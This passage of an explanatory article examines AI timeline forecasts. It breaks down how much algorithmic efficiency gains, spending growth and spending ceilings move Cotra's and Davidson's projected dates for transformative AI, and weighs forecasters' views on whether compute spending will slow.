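| Both | 2036 | 16 |
| Both, with no spending ceiling | 2034 | 18 |

Faster spending alone doesn't bring the forecast date forward, because the training run only reaches the spending ceiling sooner. Faster algorithms bring the date forward by fifteen years, and once they are included, the ceiling changes it by about two years.

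The fifteen-year shift from 2052 to 2037 depends on algorithms tripling in efficiency every year until 2037, a total gain of nearly 800,000 times. If the total gain were capped at a hundredfold, as in the earlier test, the faster algorithms would reach the cap by 2029 and the date would stay at 2052. Alexander's diagnosis is therefore right only if efficiency keeps improving far beyond a hundredfold.

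Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for a transformative model. In the simple calculation, using the study's rate unchanged gives 2044, so her cautious adjustment accounts for about half of the fifteen years. Astral Codex Ten attributes much of the rest to the choice of task. Later research found much slower progress on easy tasks such as that benchmark, where researchers had already made the simple improvements, than at the frontier of AI.

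Alexander also credits Epoch AI's growth rates with moving the forecast in Davidson's model to 2030. Crox's separate results show that the growth rates alone move it only to late 2034, and that the lower requirement accounts for the remaining shift to 2030.

### Whether spending growth will slow

Several forecasters expect growth to slow within a few years. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI and compute, said in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) projects that the growth of computation will start slowing around 2029. Both dates are close to when some financial analysts expect hyperscalers' capex to level off, at about 3% of GDP after 2027.

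Davidson's model implies the opposite, because investors spend faster once AI has shown it can do a substantial share of human work. His argument is stronger now than in 2023, since cloud revenue is growing quickly and companies have raised their spending plans several times.

In their September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues consider a loop in which higher output can pay for more computing capacity, which produces better AI and still higher output. Shortages of power or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, could interrupt it. They estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%, though the gain appears to be rising.

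Cotra's AI timelines remain longer than those of many people in the industry. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she described a panel where the moderator asked who thought AI would more likely than not do everything humans can do by 2030. Seven or eight people raised their hands, but Cotra did not because her timelines were "somewhat longer than that".

A slowdown in spending would matter more if it also slowed algorithmic progress. Suppose that, in the simple calculation with both observed rates, spending on the largest run grows only as fast as the economy from 2027. The date moves from 2036 to about 2039 if algorithms still triple in efficiency every year, but to 2046 if algorithmic progress also falls to half its pace in 2027. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on ever more computation, partly because researchers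 need it for experiments. A lack of money could therefore delay transformative AI by much more than its direct effect on the largest run suggests, even while that run still cost a small fraction of 1% of GDP.
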